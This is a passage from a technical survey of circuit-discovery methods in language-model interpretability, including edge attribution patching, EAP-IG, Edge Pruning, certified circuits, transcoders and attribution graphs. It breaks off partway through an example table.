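A proof of agreement doesn't make a circuit small. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four levels of minimality, which the XOR network illustrates:

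| Level | What it guarantees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some one component breaks the circuit | all six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works | v₁ |

Repeating the loop until no single component can be removed guarantees local minimality, but the number of tests grows with the square of the number of components. A single pass guarantees subset-minimality if the test is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. The XOR network violates this condition because v₁ works alone but v₁ and v₂ together do not. Hadad and colleagues prove that their test is monotonic under three conditions: it requires both kinds of proof, the range for the removed components includes the range for the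 inputs, and any mixture of possible activations is itself possible.

With a monotonic test, one can also find the smallest circuit of all by using blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal breaks every circuit. A working circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set. For example, if the blocking sets are {a}, {b, c} and {b, d}, the smallest working circuit is {a, b}. For the OR gate, the only blocking set is {x, y}, so the smallest working circuit contains just one input, either x or y.

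Finding all the blocking sets can take exponential time, and Hadad and colleagues stopped at sets of three. A partial list still gives a lower limit on the size of any working circuit. In some runs, the circuit from the ordinary loop matched this limit, which proves that no smaller one exists. Comparable proofs are not yet possible for GPT-2 small, because verification programs cannot handle language models.

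### Stability when the prompts change

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a different guarantee that does work for language models. It concerns how much the circuit depends on the choice of prompts. Their method wraps around any existing circuit-finding method:

1. Make 1,000 random subsamples of the prompts, leaving out each prompt with a fixed probability.
2. Find a circuit from each subsample.
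3. Count how often each component appears. Certify it as inside the circuit if its share is above a threshold such as 95%, and as outside if the share is below 5%.
4. Make no claim about the remaining components, and leave them out of the circuit.

The guarantee follows from counting the subsamples that a change could affect. Suppose each subsample leaves out each prompt with probability 0.6. If someone replaces one prompt, the 60% of subsamples without it give the same circuits as before, so a component's share can fall by at most 40 percentage points. A component that started above 95% still has a majority. If two prompts change, only 36% of subsamples leave out both, so the share could fall by 64 points and a majority is no longer guaranteed.

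In general, for a deletion probability p and a threshold τ, the number of changes that cannot reverse the decision is

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, r is 1. Raising p to 0.99 increases r to 59, but each subsample then contains only 1% of the prompts, so the original set must be large. Because the shares come from a finite number of subsamples, the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

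For GPT-2 small, Anani and colleagues applied this to a method that scores edges from averaged gradients. Both the ordinary and certified circuits reached 100% accuracy on Greater-Than, but the ordinary circuit used 4% of the edges and the certified one used 1%, or about 325 edges. On the name task, certification reduced the share of edges from 30% to 12.9%. For each task, these are the best results from several settings of p and τ. Reusing computations between subsamples kept the running time to about 2.4 times that of the original method.

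Certification removes components that appear only because of a few particular prompts, but it cannot correct errors the original method makes every time. If that method drops both inputs of an OR gate on every subsample, the procedure certifies both as outside the circuit. The accuracy scores are also a looser test than faithfulness, since a circuit can give the right answer without matching the full model's probabilities.

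### Searching over sets of heads

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, October 2026) scores sets of components to address redundancy in language models, where backup heads take over when others are removed. The paper starts from a standard example in the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it, so her throw seems to make no difference. Her throw does make a difference if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle.

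They apply the same idea to attention heads. They corrupt a set of heads M while holding some later heads W, called witnesses, at their clean values:

effect of M given W = metric(clean prompt) − metric(clean prompt, M corrupted, W held clean)

Their measure, the witness-integrated set effect (WISE), is the average of this quantity over many random choices of M and W. It can reveal a redundant head in two ways. If the head and its backup are both in M, corrupting them together shows their joint effect. If only the backup is in W, the backup cannot take over. Path patching blocks backups in the same way, but fixes every other head.

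Without witnesses, the backup name movers in the name circuit have an effect of 0.74 and the main name movers only 0.14. Averaging over witnesses changes these effects to 0.60 and 1.16, so the main name movers now rank higher. Witnesses would not help with the OR gate. Both of its inputs are active from the start, so holding y at 1 keeps the output at 1 whatever happens to x, and the output changes only when both inputs are corrupted together.

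Measuring every set is impossible. Even measuring the interactions between pairs through curvature would take a number of Hessian-vector products that grows with the square of the number of components, as Zhang and Wang note. Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead train a search procedure called JuntaLearner, which gives each head an adjustable score and repeats these steps:

1. Add random noise to the scores and select the k highest heads as the set M. Do this several times to get several sets.
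2. Choose witnesses from the later heads, if the settings call for them.
3. Corrupt each set on the same prompt pairs and measure its joint effect.
4. Use a gradient to raise the scores of heads that increase the effect.

The set size k shrinks during training, from 142 to 71, 43, 21 and finally 7 for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B. Large sets reveal effects that appear only when several heads change together, and small ones help separate the heads that matter from the rest.

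Step 3 computes exact joint effects for the sets that the procedure draws. Step 4 only approximates the gradient, because choosing the k highest heads is not differentiable. The final ranking comes mainly from these approximate gradients, clipped and summed over training. JuntaLearner therefore ranks heads less exactly in order to cover sets that no exact search could enumerate.

Its compute depends on the number of training steps, sets per step and prompt pairs per step, but not on the number of heads. On Llama-3.1-8B, training took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for patching every head exactly. On GPT-2 small and Qwen3-1.7B, which have fewer heads, training took 2 to 8 times longer than exact patching.

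Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the resulting rankings on five tasks in each of the three models. They measured how much of the behaviour disappears when the top heads are corrupted, how faithful a circuit those heads form, and how specific the damage is to the task. Each score is an average over circuit sizes that gives extra weight to small circuits, and higher is better:

| Method | Behaviour removed | Faithfulness | Specificity |
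|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact single-head effects, sorted with their sign | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Exact single-head effects, sorted by size | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Edge attribution patching, sorted with sign | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner is only about 0.01 better than exact single-head patching, although its lead is clearer on Llama-3.1-8B. Sorting the exact effects by signed value rather than absolute value makes a much larger difference. The top-row results use the best of 24 to 76 settings for each model and task, chosen separately for each measure, which favours JuntaLearner.

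The experiments give stronger support for testing sets of heads than for using witnesses. Starting with large sets and shrinking them improved all three scores in all three models, compared with training on single heads. Holding all eligible witnesses fixed lowered all three scores in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-1.7B, it improved specificity but worsened the other two scores. The default setting for every model uses no witnesses.

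## Scoring or learning all edges at once: EAP-IG and Edge Pruning

ACDC tests edges one at a time, which makes it impractical for models with millions of them. A researcher can instead estimate every edge's effect from a gradient and keep the highest-scoring edges, or attach an adjustable weight to every edge and train all the weights together.

### Edge attribution patching

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used attribution patching to build circuits from edges. The score of an edge from one component (the sender) to a later one (the receiver) is

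edge score = (sender's corrupted output − sender's clean output) · gradient of the metric at the receiver's input

A receiver's input is a sum of earlier outputs, so all edges into it share one gradient. GPT-2 small has 157 senders, including the token embedding, and 445 receiving inputs, including three for each head. Two forward passes and one backward pass give all the differences and gradients, as in ordinary attribution patching. Each of the 32,491 edge scores is then the dot product of a sender's difference and a receiver's gradient.

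To build a circuit with EAP, Syed and colleagues averaged each edge's absolute score over a set of prompt pairs and kept the k edges with the highest averages. One run gives circuits of every size, while ACDC needs a new search for each threshold. EAP cannot use KL divergence from the full model as its metric, because that divergence is at its minimum of zero when nothing is patched, which makes its gradient zero for every edge.

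### Poor estimates, useful rankings

Syed and colleagues used the area under the curve, as Conmy and colleagues had, to compare how well EAP and ACDC recovered known circuits for three tasks. These were the name task, Greater-Than and completing Python docstrings, for which earlier work had found a circuit in a four-layer model. EAP did best on two of the tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence did best on the other.

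EAP's estimates were poor on the docstring task, where they explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects (R² = 0.27). The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, so true effects were typically about half their estimates. For the worst outliers, the metric levelled off as the activation moved towards its corrupted value, so the gradient at the clean activation overestimated the change.

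Errors of this size can leave a circuit unchanged because it depends only on which edges rank above the cut-off. Doubling every score, for example, would select the same edges. Suppose five edges have true effects of 0.50, 0.40, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01, and estimates of 0.70, 1.10, 0.03, 0.09 and 0.02. Two of the estimates are more than double the true effect, and two neighbouring pairs are in the wrong order, but the same two edges still rank highest. Real models also have a few edges with much larger scores than the rest. On the name task, only six edges outside the hand-found circuit had scores beyond ±0.25.

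EAP can compare well with ACDC despite estimating the effects that ACDC measures exactly, because ACDC's search is inexact. EAP can have more estimation error than ACDC but less search error. Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first and then running ACDC on the edges it keeps, which gave better results than EAP alone on the docstring task.

### Overlap with a known circuit

Recovering a hand-found circuit is weak evidence that a method works. Syed and colleagues point out that hand-found circuits contain mistakes, and that none exist for behaviours nobody has explained yet.

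A circuit can also contain nearly all the right components and still not work. Hanna and colleagues found that the smallest EAP circuit with at least 90% of the components in the hand-found name circuit had 0% faithfulness, no better than corrupting every edge in the model. The corresponding circuit for Greater-Than reached 51%.

On subject-verb agreement, where the model should follow "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb, EAP's circuits of about 250 edges overlapped heavily with those from exact patching but had poor faithfulness. This was probably because they lacked a single edge, the one from the token embedding to the first MLP.

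Another weakness of the area under the curve is that it covers circuits of every size, including ones too large to be useful. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), a graph-learning method had a similar area to ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG, but those three recovered more of the true edges when circuits could be no larger than the correct one.

### Averaging gradients over blended prompts

EAP-IG, which Hanna and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies integrated gradients to edges. It averages the gradient over m inputs that lie between the corrupted and clean prompts:

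edge score = (sender's corrupted output − sender's clean output) · average gradient at the receiver's input

EAP-IG blends token embeddings because text itself cannot be blended. With m = 5, it runs the model on inputs that are 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% clean. The KL divergence from the full model is no longer zero on the blended inputs, so it can serve as a metric.

With five steps, EAP-IG is about five times slower than EAP. In tests with 2 to 50 steps on three tasks, two steps gave unfaithful circuits for Greater-Than, but three or more worked about equally well. Hanna and colleagues suggest that so few steps are enough because the clean and corrupted prompts are close together, and because faithful circuits may not require accurate estimates.

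Integrating each component's activation separately would be much slower. Changing one component's output changes the inputs of everything after it, so only components that run in parallel can share a pass. For GPT-2 small, five steps each for the embedding, every attention layer and every MLP would take 125 forward and backward passes. EAP-IG takes five because the blended prompts change the whole model at once. On the six tasks that Hanna and colleagues studied, a layer-by-layer version gave circuits about as faithful as EAP-IG's. A simpler method, which averages the gradients at just the clean and corrupted prompts, matched EAP-IG on every task except subject-verb agreement.

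Because all the activations move together, an EAP-IG score doesn't isolate the effect of one edge. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, identify a related flaw. EAP-IG weights every step equally, even though an activation may change much more in one step than in another. Suppose an activation goes from 0 to 0.9 to 1.0 over two steps, and the gradients at the start of the steps are 2 and 0. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 1.0 by the average gradient of 1, which gives 1.0. Weighting each gradient by the activation's change in that step gives 2 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 1.8. Their method, CEAP, uses the second calculation and takes about as much compute as EAP-IG.

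### Faithfulness on six tasks

Hanna and colleagues compared circuits from EAP, EAP-IG and exact edge patching in GPT-2 small. Taking the highest-scoring edges often leaves components with no path to the output, so they built each circuit backwards from the output. At each step, they added the edge with the largest absolute score among those leading into a component already in the circuit. They then removed any component that nothing fed into.

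| Task | Faithfulness of the circuits |
|---|---|
| Names | Exact patching soon passes 0.8, while EAP and EAP-IG level off at 0.6 |
| Gender bias ("The nurse said that") | Exact patching leads up to 500 edges, but all three exceed 0.8 |
| Greater-Than | EAP-IG is about 0.1 above EAP for small circuits |
| Country of a capital city | EAP-IG is at least 0.2 above EAP at every size |
| Subject-verb agreement | EAP stays completely unfaithful until 1,000 edges, while EAP-IG does well with far fewer |
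| Categories ("diamonds, and other") | With 2,000 edges, EAP-IG with KL divergence reaches 1 and EAP about half |

On the category task, EAP-IG's best circuit also beat the circuits from exact patching. Hanna and colleagues caution that the circuit may score well because it leaves out heads that work against the right answer.

EAP-IG's advantage over EAP comes from ranking the most important edges better, not from consistently smaller estimation errors. Its scores correlate better with the exact effects, at above 0.8 on every task, but it ranks the full set of edges worse than EAP does. Its ranking agrees better with exact patching only among roughly the top 50 edges. Those edges matter most for a small circuit, and the order of the thousands of edges with almost no effect hardly matters.

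Hanna and colleagues also tested whether overlap shows that two tasks use the same mechanism. They ran each task's circuit on the other tasks and compared the resulting faithfulness with the Jaccard index, the number of parts two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Across all pairs, faithfulness and component overlap had a correlation of 0.86, but much of this came from pairs with very high or very low overlap. The circuits for categories and capital cities had a component overlap of 0.58. The category circuit was 61% faithful on capitals, but the capitals circuit was 20% faithful on categories. The Jaccard index is the same in both directions, so it cannot show this difference.

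### How much the circuit changes with the prompts

A circuit is an estimate from a limited set of prompts, and another set might give another circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this for EAP-IG in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts with replacement, so that some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. They then ran the whole search on each dataset and compared the circuits. They also tried fresh datasets and paraphrased prompts:

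| What changed | Mean Jaccard index | Prompts where circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling with replacement | 0.561 | 44% |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Two circuits of 100 edges with an index of 0.561 share about 72 edges. The paraphrasing test left out subject-verb agreement, so its figures are not fully comparable with the others.

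Some of this variation comes from the model. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of an edge typically varied between prompts by about half its mean. EAP's estimates added noise, and their standard deviation was often larger than the mean. But averaging removes most of this noise. With 1,000 prompts, a standard deviation equal to the mean leaves an uncertainty of about 3% of the mean. Many of the changes in the circuits are therefore probably among edges close to the cut-off, where a small difference in score determines whether an edge stays. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may have a stable core and a changing periphery, which their measure would not detect because it counts all edges equally.

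The choice of settings had even larger effects. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, two versions of EAP-IG gave Greater-Than circuits of 28 and 10 edges with an index of 0.086, which means they shared only three edges. The versions differed in whether they combined scores by sum or median, and in whether removed edges carried average or corrupted values. On the name task, one comparison gave an index of 0.071, but every circuit in that test disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so the low index is weak evidence about how stable a faithful circuit would be.

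Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the index over at least 100 resamples. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, but the average in their own resampling test is well below that.

Changing the scoring rule can help. Wu and colleagues found circuits on four samples of 1,000 prompts each, and CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's and were similarly faithful. However, a better score cannot remove differences that come from the model. When they found a separate circuit for each subject-verb prompt in GPT-2 small, the prompts fell into two groups by sentence template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. A circuit averaged over many templates may therefore combine several mechanisms and may not work for a template that the researcher left out.

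### Learning a mask over every edge

The other approach doesn't score edges separately. Subnetwork probing, which Conmy and colleagues compared with ACDC, trains a weight for each component. Edge Pruning, from Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, trains a weight z for each edge. During training, each receiver's input is

input = sum over senders of [z × current output + (1 − z) × corrupted output]

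An edge stays in the circuit when z = 1 and carries its corrupted value when z = 0. Gradient descent adjusts all the z values to reduce the KL divergence from the full model, while the model's weights stay fixed. Each edge's effect on the loss depends on the current state of all the others, so the search accounts for their interactions.

A circuit needs every z to be 0 or 1, but gradient descent needs values that can change smoothly. Edge Pruning handles this with a relaxation called the hard concrete distribution:

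z = 1.2 × sigmoid(log α + noise) − 0.1, with results below 0 set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1

The optimiser trains log α. When the noise is zero, log α values of −3, 0 and 3 give z values of 0, 0.5 and 1. Stretching the sigmoid allows z to reach exactly 0 or 1. The noise is redrawn at each step and sometimes moves z from 0 or 1 to a value in between, where the gradient can still change log α.

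A penalty controls how many edges remain. If s is the share of edges removed and t is the target share, the penalty is

λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²

Gradient descent adjusts the mask to lower the total loss, while gradient ascent adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ to increase the penalty when s misses the target. In GPT-2 small, Bhaskar and colleagues raised t steadily from 0 over the first 2,500 of 3,000 training steps. The mask usually ended slightly below the target, so they sometimes set t as high as 1.1, which no mask can reach. They also added a second mask that switches off all of a component's outgoing edges at once, because high sparsity was hard to reach with edge masks alone. After training, they rounded each z to 0 or 1, using a cut-off that preserved the overall share of edges.

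Each receiver now has its own mixture of inputs, so the model has to store every earlier output separately instead of keeping a single running total in the residual stream. This takes much more memory.

### Cost on GPT-2 small

Bhaskar and colleagues compared three methods on a version of the name task with 30 templates. All the circuits left out about 96.6% of the edges, and every run used one H100 GPU:

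| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time | KL, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 s | not run | not run |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.78 | 12,260 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 0.20 | 3,042 s |

Choosing between the two names at random would give a divergence of 0.69, so only Edge Pruning's circuit did better than guessing. Edge Pruning's running time barely grows with the dataset because it always runs for 3,000 steps of 32 examples each. With 200 examples, it uses each one 480 times, and with 100,000, it uses almost all of them once. It is the fastest method on the larger dataset, but this matters little in practice because the extra examples did not improve EAP's circuit, so a researcher could have stopped at 200.

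EAP-IG was published only a few months earlier and is missing from this comparison, so the table shows how far Edge Pruning improved on plain EAP. The number of passes for 200 name prompts shows where EAP-IG fits in terms of cost:

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each edge | 6,498,200 | none |
| EAP | 400 | 200 |
| EAP-IG, five steps | 1,200 | 1,000 |
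| Edge Pruning, 3,000 steps | 96,000, plus corrupted runs | 96,000 |

### Two circuits in CodeLlama-13B

Bhaskar and colleagues then applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B, which has 3,872,820 edges, on the task of evaluating expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". They found one circuit using prompts with an instruction and another using prompts with three worked examples. They trained on 3,840 expressions, and each run took about 35 hours on 32 H100 GPUs, or about 1,120 GPU-hours.

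| Edges kept | Number | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
| Instruction circuit | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Examples circuit | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

Each circuit has less than 0.04% of the edges, and its accuracy is within three percentage points of the full model's on its own kind of prompt. But accuracy overstates how closely the circuits match the model. The instruction circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 90% of prompts, and the examples circuit on 91.25%. The disagreements included some expressions that only the model got right and others that only the circuit got right.

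The two circuits share 62.7% of the smaller circuit's edges, and each works fairly well on the other's prompts. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the model uses much of the same mechanism in both settings. The results on swapped prompts support this better than the overlap does. The researchers could explain only a small part of either circuit. In one pair of heads, the earlier head attends from "and" or "or" to the value before it, and the later head attends from the next value back to the operator. They suspect that this pair computes the result but did not test this with interventions.

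### Separate scores and joint masks

Scoring edges separately can miss components that matter mainly in combination. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, found that EAP dropped some of the S-inhibition heads from the name circuit when removing about 94% of the edges. Their hybrid method uses EAP to remove only the least promising edges, then trains a mask on the rest. It kept all four heads. The hybrid took 1,579 seconds, compared with 4 for EAP and 2,921 for Edge Pruning. Its KL divergence was 0.188, compared with 0.190 for Edge Pruning. They tested only one task in one small model.

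Joint training tends to drop backup edges, because the penalty favors removing any edge that another can replace. Subnetwork probing likewise kept only one input of the OR gate. Each run also gives a circuit of only one size, and an edge's weight is not an estimate of its effect. Edge Pruning measures the loss by running the masked model, so it avoids the kind of estimation error that EAP has. However, it is subject to search error, because it can settle on a mask far from the best one, and rounding the weights changes the mask again.

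A trained mask might also produce the right output by a route the full model does not use. As a partial check, Bhaskar and colleagues removed each edge in a circuit from both the circuit and the full model. Edges that mattered in the model also mattered in the circuit, but some mattered only in the circuit. They suggest this is because the circuit lacks backups that the model has, and they advise confirming any finding on the full model.

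### Many circuits for one task

When Bhaskar and colleagues repeated Edge Pruning with 12 random seeds on three tasks, the circuits were about equally faithful, but pairs of them had a Jaccard index of only 0.5 to 0.7. Much of this agreement may come from the training loss. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that the lowest index between any two Edge Pruning circuits for the name task was 0.340 when the mask was trained to match the model's full output, and 0.064 when it was trained only to produce the right name.

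Chen and colleagues then deliberately searched for different circuits using DiscoGP, a mask-learning method that sets removed edges to zero. They added a penalty for reusing edges from an earlier circuit. For the name task in GPT-2, they found two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. The circuits shared 96 edges, for an index of 0.041. They found similar pairs for every other task they tried.

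They argue that the model contains several working mechanisms at once, none of which is *the* circuit. Their own data leave room for doubt, because removing the first circuit's edges from the full model leaves over 92% of the second circuit's edges in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%. Either the 96 shared edges are essential or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is ablated. Accuracy is also a looser standard than matching the model's logit difference, since it only requires choosing the right name.

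These results still weaken low overlap as evidence that two behaviours have different mechanisms. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports that the circuits Edge Pruning found for predicting two consecutive tokens share no edges, and concludes that the model uses mostly different mechanisms for them. To support that conclusion, a researcher would also need to know how much two circuits for the same token overlap when only the random seed changes.

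High overlap between circuits is no more reliable. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) selected the top 10% of components for each prompt on six tasks in five models, then kept those selected for at least half of a task's prompts. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap index of 0.56, while the circuits that EAP-IG and relevance patching found for the same task had an index of only 0.23. The method therefore affected the circuit more than the task did. Removing a task's own EAP-IG circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Most of the shared components were whole MLPs, which many tasks need. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but few neurons recurred from one prompt to the next.

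### What researchers use now

EAP-IG has stayed in use longer than most of the competing methods from 2024. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, recommends it as the default, and researchers have applied it to newer models, such as Qwen 3 4B in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026). *Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation* (2026) uses five steps, while *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) uses 30.

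Newer variants have not always done better than EAP-IG. EAP-GP averages gradients along a different path, chosen to avoid regions where the metric is flat. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares the two methods on two tasks in a standard model and an adversarially trained one, and EAP-IG did better in every comparison. On the name task in the standard model, the area under the faithfulness curve was 0.87 for EAP-IG and −0.97 for EAP-GP. Building connected circuits backwards from the output improved both methods, but EAP-IG still did better.

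Learned masks are no longer limited to edges. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) argues that edge masks require too much computation as models grow, and instead trains masks on units ranging from whole layers to single neurons. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) applies DiscoGP to speech models, with masks on individual weights as well as edges.

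Other work tries to avoid corrupted prompts. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collect gradients from paraphrases of the same prompt and look for directions the gradients share. On 12 tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, their rankings were about as good as those from EAP methods, or better, but both models are small. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes two extensions that make EAP more detailed. One scores edges between token positions, and the other uses EAP-IG to find a circuit for a single prompt.

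## Attribution graphs for an 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku

A circuit made of heads, MLPs or neurons shows where a computation happens, but often not what each part does, because one head or neuron can play several unrelated roles. One likely reason is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Attribution graphs use learned features as components, which makes the circuits easier to read. However, this requires training a second network to supply the features, and the graph describes a model built from that network rather than the original model.

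### Circuits made of features

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, applied attribution patching to features in Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters. Their features come from sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite an activation x as

x = sum of (feature activation × feature direction) + constant + error

Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the total activation of the features, so only a few are active at a time. The error is the part of x that the features fail to capture, which here was 1 to 15% of the variance.

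The equation holds exactly when the error is included, so a researcher can treat the features and the error as parts of the original model and patch either. Marks and colleagues gave each error its own node in the circuit. Nobody can interpret an error node, but its estimated effect shows how much of the behaviour the features leave unexplained. The researchers estimated effects with integrated gradients, because plain attribution patching underestimated the effects of nodes in the first MLP and the early residual stream.

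On subject-verb agreement, feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. This comparison favours features because each error node counts as one node but is a whole vector. Removing the residual stream's error nodes severely damaged performance.

The neurons were also a weak baseline. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of neuron in Llama-3.1-8B. Circuits built from the activations inside an MLP were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the entries of its output vector, which earlier work had used for comparison. Using relevance patching to score the inner activations, Arora and colleagues reached almost perfect faithfulness with about 200 neurons, which matches sparse autoencoder features. These circuits have no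 error nodes and need no second network. However, a small circuit can still be hard to read, and the case for features now depends more on how easily people can interpret them than on how few a circuit needs.

Marks and colleagues tested this kind of readability with a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses. Its training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so it learned to rely on gender, and its accuracy on a balanced set of biographies was 61.9%. The researchers found a circuit of 67 features and removed the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession, which raised accuracy to 88.5%. They gave up on the same experiment with neurons because they could interpret almost no neurons.

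Features can also be used to search for behaviours that nobody chose in advance, which patching between two prompts cannot do. Marks and colleagues grouped passages of ordinary text by the model's internal activations or gradients, then found a circuit for each group. Their metric was the probability of the token that actually came next, and they set features to zero instead of using a corrupted prompt. This produced thousands of circuits. In one group, the model continues sequences, for example by following "A3 … A" with "4". The circuit for this group combines features for counting upward with narrower features that copy from the earlier "3". Marks and colleagues call the evaluation of these groups and circuits an open problem, so the thousands of automatically found circuits should not be counted as explained behaviours.

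### Transcoders

Sparse autoencoder features describe the activations before and after an MLP, but not what happens inside it. An input feature typically affects a very large number of neurons, each with its own non-linear response, so its influence on an output feature depends on everything else that is active. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda addressed this in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) with transcoders, which learn to predict an MLP's output from its input using sparse features in place of the neurons. Each feature has an encoder vector that reads from the input and a decoder vector that writes to the output. The direct influence of one feature on a later one through the residual stream is then just the earlier feature's activation multiplied by the dot product of its decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector.

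Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built attribution graphs on this idea. They used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With x(ℓ) for the residual stream at layer ℓ, the features and the predicted MLP output ŷ(ℓ) are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = sum over layers k ≤ ℓ of W_dec(k→ℓ) · a(k)

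JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise replaces it with 0. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

reconstruction loss = sum over layers of ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖²

sparsity loss = λ × sum over all features of tanh(c × decoder length × activation)

Here y(ℓ) is the real MLP output, and λ and c are hyperparameters. The tanh function levels off at 1, so an input of 0.1 adds 0.10 to the sum, an input of 1 adds 0.76, and inputs of 3 and 30 both add about 1. The sparsity loss therefore roughly counts the active features and penalises a strong activation little more than a moderate one.

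Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders for 18L, a small research model with 18 layers, and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The largest transcoder for 18L has 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token.

Cross-layer transcoder features can write to many layers, which shortens the paths in the graph. In many models the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so the model has to keep amplifying any information that later layers use. Per-layer transcoders use a new feature each time the information is amplified. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", they produced a path of length seven made entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in layer 1. The average path from a prompt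 token to the output was 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones.

The shorter path in the cross-layer graph may also be wrong. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforce each other through several layers. The cross-layer graph omits this reinforcement. If the original model does work this way, the shorter path is a substitution error.

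### A substitute that matches on one prompt

Replacing every MLP with the transcoder's prediction gives the replacement model. Its errors build up from layer to layer, and even with the largest transcoder for 18L, it chooses the same next token as the original on only about half of a set of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trace computations through a local replacement model, which they build anew for each prompt:

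1. Run the original model on the prompt. Save its attention patterns, its MLP outputs and the scaling factors from layer normalisation.
2. Compute which transcoder features are active, and replace the MLP outputs with the transcoder's predictions.
3. At every layer and token position, add an error term equal to the real MLP output minus the prediction.
4. Keep the attention patterns, scaling factors and error terms fixed from then on.

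On this prompt, the local replacement model has exactly the same activations and logits as the original model. The error terms guarantee this match for any transcoder, however bad, so it isn't evidence that the two models work the same way. A worse transcoder would leave more of the computation in the error terms.

Step 4 simplifies the rest of the analysis because it leaves the feature thresholds as the only non-linear steps. Once its attention pattern is fixed, a head only applies a fixed linear transformation to information from earlier positions. Layer normalisation with a fixed scaling factor only multiplies by a constant.

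### Edges as exact sums

An attribution graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. A feature that is active at two token positions has two nodes. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

edge weight = activation of s × w(s→t)

where w(s→t) is how much the input to t changes for each unit of activation in s, counting every route that passes only through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Routes through other features appear in the graph as paths of several edges. In full,

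w(s→t) = sum over layers k of (decoder of s for layer k)ᵀ · J(k) · (encoder of t)

The sum runs from the layer of s to the last layer before t. J(k) is the matrix of slopes between the residual stream after layer k and the residual stream that t reads, with all non-linear parts held constant.

Suppose that four nodes feed a target feature with a threshold of 0.7:

| Source | Activation | w(s→t) | Edge weight |
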